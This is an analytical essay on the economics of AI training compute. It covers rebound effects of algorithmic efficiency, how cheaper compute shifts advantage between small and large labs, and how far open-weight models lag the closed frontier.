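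The general rule depends on the price elasticity of demand, η (eta), which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If η is 0.5, for instance, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%. What developers want here is effective compute, meaning the hardware's FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithm. If efficiency rises by a factor g and chips cost the same as before:

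price of effective compute changes by 1/g

demand for effective compute changes by g^η

hardware use changes by g^η / g = g^(η − 1)

Hardware use therefore falls if η is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. For an algorithm that triples efficiency, the results are:

| Elasticity η | Hardware use afterwards | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
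| 1.5 | 1.73 | 210% |

A company whose training emits 29,500 tonnes of CO2e a year would emit about 17,000 tonnes afterwards if η were 0.5, and 51,000 if it were 1.5.

The formula includes only the cost of compute, so it overstates the response to a better algorithm. Cottier and colleagues found that computing hardware made up roughly half to two thirds of the cost of developing a model, and staff most of the rest. If compute is half the cost of a project, tripling its efficiency cuts the total cost by only a third. With an elasticity of 1.5 for whole projects, the number of projects would rise 1.84-fold while each used a third of the compute, so hardware use would fall to 61% of its old level. Staff costs matter less if the company spends its savings on larger runs, which need few extra staff.

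The formula also assumes that anyone can buy more chips at the current price. In a shortage, another customer rents the GPUs that an efficient laboratory gives up. Total use then stays the same whatever the elasticity, and emissions fall only if companies later build fewer chips and data centres.

### What the growth in compute can prove

At first sight, the recent record supports Jevons. Algorithms for language models became about three times more efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, according to the central estimate. Yet frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. The leading companies haven't used better algorithms to shrink their computing budgets.

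If lower prices were the only reason for this growth, it would be easy to calculate the elasticity. Chips have become cheaper too, so the calculation needs a second factor, h, for the growth in computation per dollar. The price of effective compute falls by g × h, and the number of FLOP changes by

(gh)^η / g = g^(η − 1) × h^η

With g = 3 and h = 1.49, the rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips, fivefold growth in compute requires an elasticity of about 1.8, which would mean backfire.

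But demand also grows for reasons other than price. People discover new uses for AI, customers pay more for it, and investors give developers money in the hope of future profits. If these other causes would multiply demand by d each year at constant prices, the formula becomes d × g^(η − 1) × h^η, and very different elasticities fit the same record:

| Elasticity η | Yearly growth in demand from other causes | Compute growth without better algorithms | Compute growth with them |
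|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1-fold | 8.7-fold | 5-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 5-fold |

Each year's better algorithms cut compute use by 42% in the first row and raise it by 73% in the second, compared with what it would have been without them. The fivefold growth alone isn't enough to tell which row is accurate.

Sales of AI chips suggest that the other causes are strong. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, although performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled with a new generation of chips, but growth in capacity sold has slowed to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cheaper chips had been the main cause of the growth, capacity should have grown fastest while performance per dollar was rising. This pattern doesn't rule out a large rebound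 from algorithmic efficiency, which improved throughout.

Causation can also run the other way. A company that buys more compute can run more experiments, and so may discover more efficient algorithms. Investment can also pay for both chips and algorithm researchers, in which case compute and efficiency would both grow even if neither affected the other.

Luccioni and colleagues' shipment figures are therefore not an estimate of elasticity. The researchers note that economy-wide rebounds have historically been difficult to measure. A better test for training would be whether compute use grew faster at companies that adopted an efficient method early than at similar companies that adopted it later. This would require developers to disclose far more about their training.

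### The value of the extra training

An efficiency gain can still be useful when it leads to a rebound. If η is exactly 1, a threefold gain in efficiency leaves hardware use unchanged but gives developers three times as much effective training, which could mean better models, more experiments or more people who can afford to train a model.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, describes a version of this argument in which cheaper AI spreads through the economy and raises productivity and welfare. The paper objects that unemployment, inequality between countries and a long period in which wages lag behind growth could outweigh the benefit of lower prices. This objection concerns AI as a whole, and it is weak when applied to a university that uses a cheaper algorithm to run more experiments.

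The argument that efficient training widens access therefore conflicts with the argument that it saves electricity. A student who now trains a GPT-2-level model 30 times in a month uses electricity that nobody would have used for this purpose when one run cost $43,000. These extra runs are a rebound, but they are also what people who want wider access to training hope for. A more efficient algorithm can serve both aims only if the extra runs use less compute than it saves on runs that would have happened anyway.

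The rival remedies also differ in how much they encourage extra computing. More efficient chips lower the price of computation, so they can cause the same rebound as more efficient algorithms. A shared public computer is meant to increase use. Cleaner power reduces the emissions from each kilowatt-hour without making training much cheaper, so it gives developers little reason to train more. If a grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour fell to an eighth of their current level, electricity use would have to grow eightfold to cancel the benefit.

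### Who gains from cheaper training

Even if developers reuse all the compute they save, the benefits could go mainly to small laboratories or mainly to large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every laboratory, rich or poor, can train a better model on the same budget.

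They write the relationship as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. In the basic version everyone has access to both improvements, and everyone's budget stays the same.

Suppose a university has $10,000 to spend on training and a company has $100 million. Suppose also that a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and that $10 of compute initially yields a score of 10.

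| Laboratory | At first | After a 10-fold efficiency gain | After a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Company | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Company, if no model can score above 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Company, if its budget also grows tenfold each time | 80 | 100 | 120 |

A score of 60 cost $1 million at first, and the university can eventually reach it for $10,000, which is the access effect. The company also gains 20 points, so it still leads by 40. The lead shrinks to 30 if scores have a ceiling and grows to 60 if the company keeps raising its budget.

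Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget hardly helps there. In other areas, such as financial trading or lawsuits, a small lead can be worth a great deal because only the better side wins. They also expect leading companies to extend their advantage by investing more and by keeping their best methods secret, which gives them the performance effect without giving anyone else access. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023.

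### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small laboratories will eventually come close to the leaders even if the leaders' budgets grow much faster. Their reason is diminishing returns. They use a scaling law of the form

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor below which the loss can't fall. One developer always spends $1,000 on training. The other starts with the same amount but increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold each year. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the second's 14-fold.

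The gap in loss between the two first widens and then shrinks, because both approach the same floor. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and has fallen to 0.09 after ten years. If loss improved more slowly with compute, as in the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the peak would come after about a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues date the start to 2017, when $1,000 could still pay for one of the best models, so the gap in loss should be about half its peak by 2026. In practice, small-budget models are much further behind the frontier than that suggests. Karpathy's $73 training run beat GPT-2, but that model is from 2019, and nobody would expect $1,000 to produce a rival to the best models of 2026. A shrinking gap in loss evidently doesn't guarantee that the gap in capabilities shrinks too.

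*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, shows that both can happen, depending on how performance is measured. If a score has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, and more compute never lowers it, the two models' scores eventually converge because both approach the same limit.

Measures without an upper limit usually don't converge. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. The length of task a model can complete at a given success rate grows faster than that. If every step has a small chance of failure, halving that chance roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete at the same success rate.

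Their simplified formula for accuracy shows the difference. If an answer takes T tokens and the model's excess loss (its loss above the floor) is L, the chance that all the tokens are right is about e^(−LT). The table applies this formula to the two developers in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*.

| Years after the start | Gap in loss | 10-token answers right, fixed budget | 10-token answers right, growing budget | How much longer the second model's answers can be at equal accuracy |
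|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 1% | 8% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.09 | 36% | 87% | 7 times |
| 20 | 0.01 | 88% | 99.8% | 52 times |

The fixed-budget developer falls far behind on short answers and then nearly catches up, but the ratio in the last column keeps growing. Users who need short answers could eventually switch to the cheap model, while those who want to delegate increasingly long tasks would keep paying for the expensive one.

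The last row illustrates the mathematics and can't be a forecast, because a budget that starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year would, after 20 years, exceed $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. The formula also treats tokens as independent, although one mistake in a real answer often leads to others.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technology, as they do in chess. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though it may still help someone who wants to beat other chess programs.

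The rebound also depends on what customers want. If they mostly want something with a natural limit, such as accurate transcription, developers have less reason to keep spending once their models are good enough, so efficiency gains are more likely to reduce compute use. If customers keep paying for longer and harder tasks, demand for effective compute can grow for much longer.

There is little direct evidence on small training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute. They found that small models' disadvantage on a demanding knowledge test looked constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive. Their argument relies on models learning to predict a fixed body of human text, so they are also unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic training data, which have driven much of the recent progress.

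### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models provide another test, because many people compare them with the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

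Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. The lag may be shorter on public tests because some developers trained their open models on similar questions.

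In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer exercises. This fits the idea that closed models keep their lead longer on tasks with many steps. Part of the lag in this field may be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

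These lags don't fit the calculation behind the claim that developers with small budgets catch up, though they seem to support the claim itself. In that calculation, effective compute grows 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.9-fold for a developer with a fixed budget. The developer with the fixed budget therefore needs about 1.9 years to match each year of the leader's progress (ln 14 / ln 3.9), and would reach the leader's five-year level after almost ten years. The lag would grow by about six months every year, even while the gap in loss was shrinking.

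Open-weight models have not fallen steadily further behind the leading models. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. To keep the lag this stable, the developers of open models must have increased their effective compute about as fast as the leaders did, or saved compute by learning from the leaders' methods and outputs.

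Most of these developers are well-funded companies. Meta and Amazon are among the richest in the world, and Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a single year. Maier reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that K3.1 Pro, which builds on it, received substantially more compute for reinforcement learning. A short lag therefore shows that several companies can stay close to the frontier, but not that universities have caught up in training.

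Universities do benefit as users, especially of open models small enough to run on their own hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer GPU lag the frontier by a year or less. So a researcher with one good graphics card can study abilities that were new about a year earlier, provided that some company has paid to train the model and chosen to release it.

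The lag may also understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because it counts only models the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might also pull further ahead by using their customers' feedback for reinforcement learning. It calls the long-term course of open models "more of an economics question" than one of ability. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that the gap in compute can keep growing only while the leaders' revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, as it has so far.
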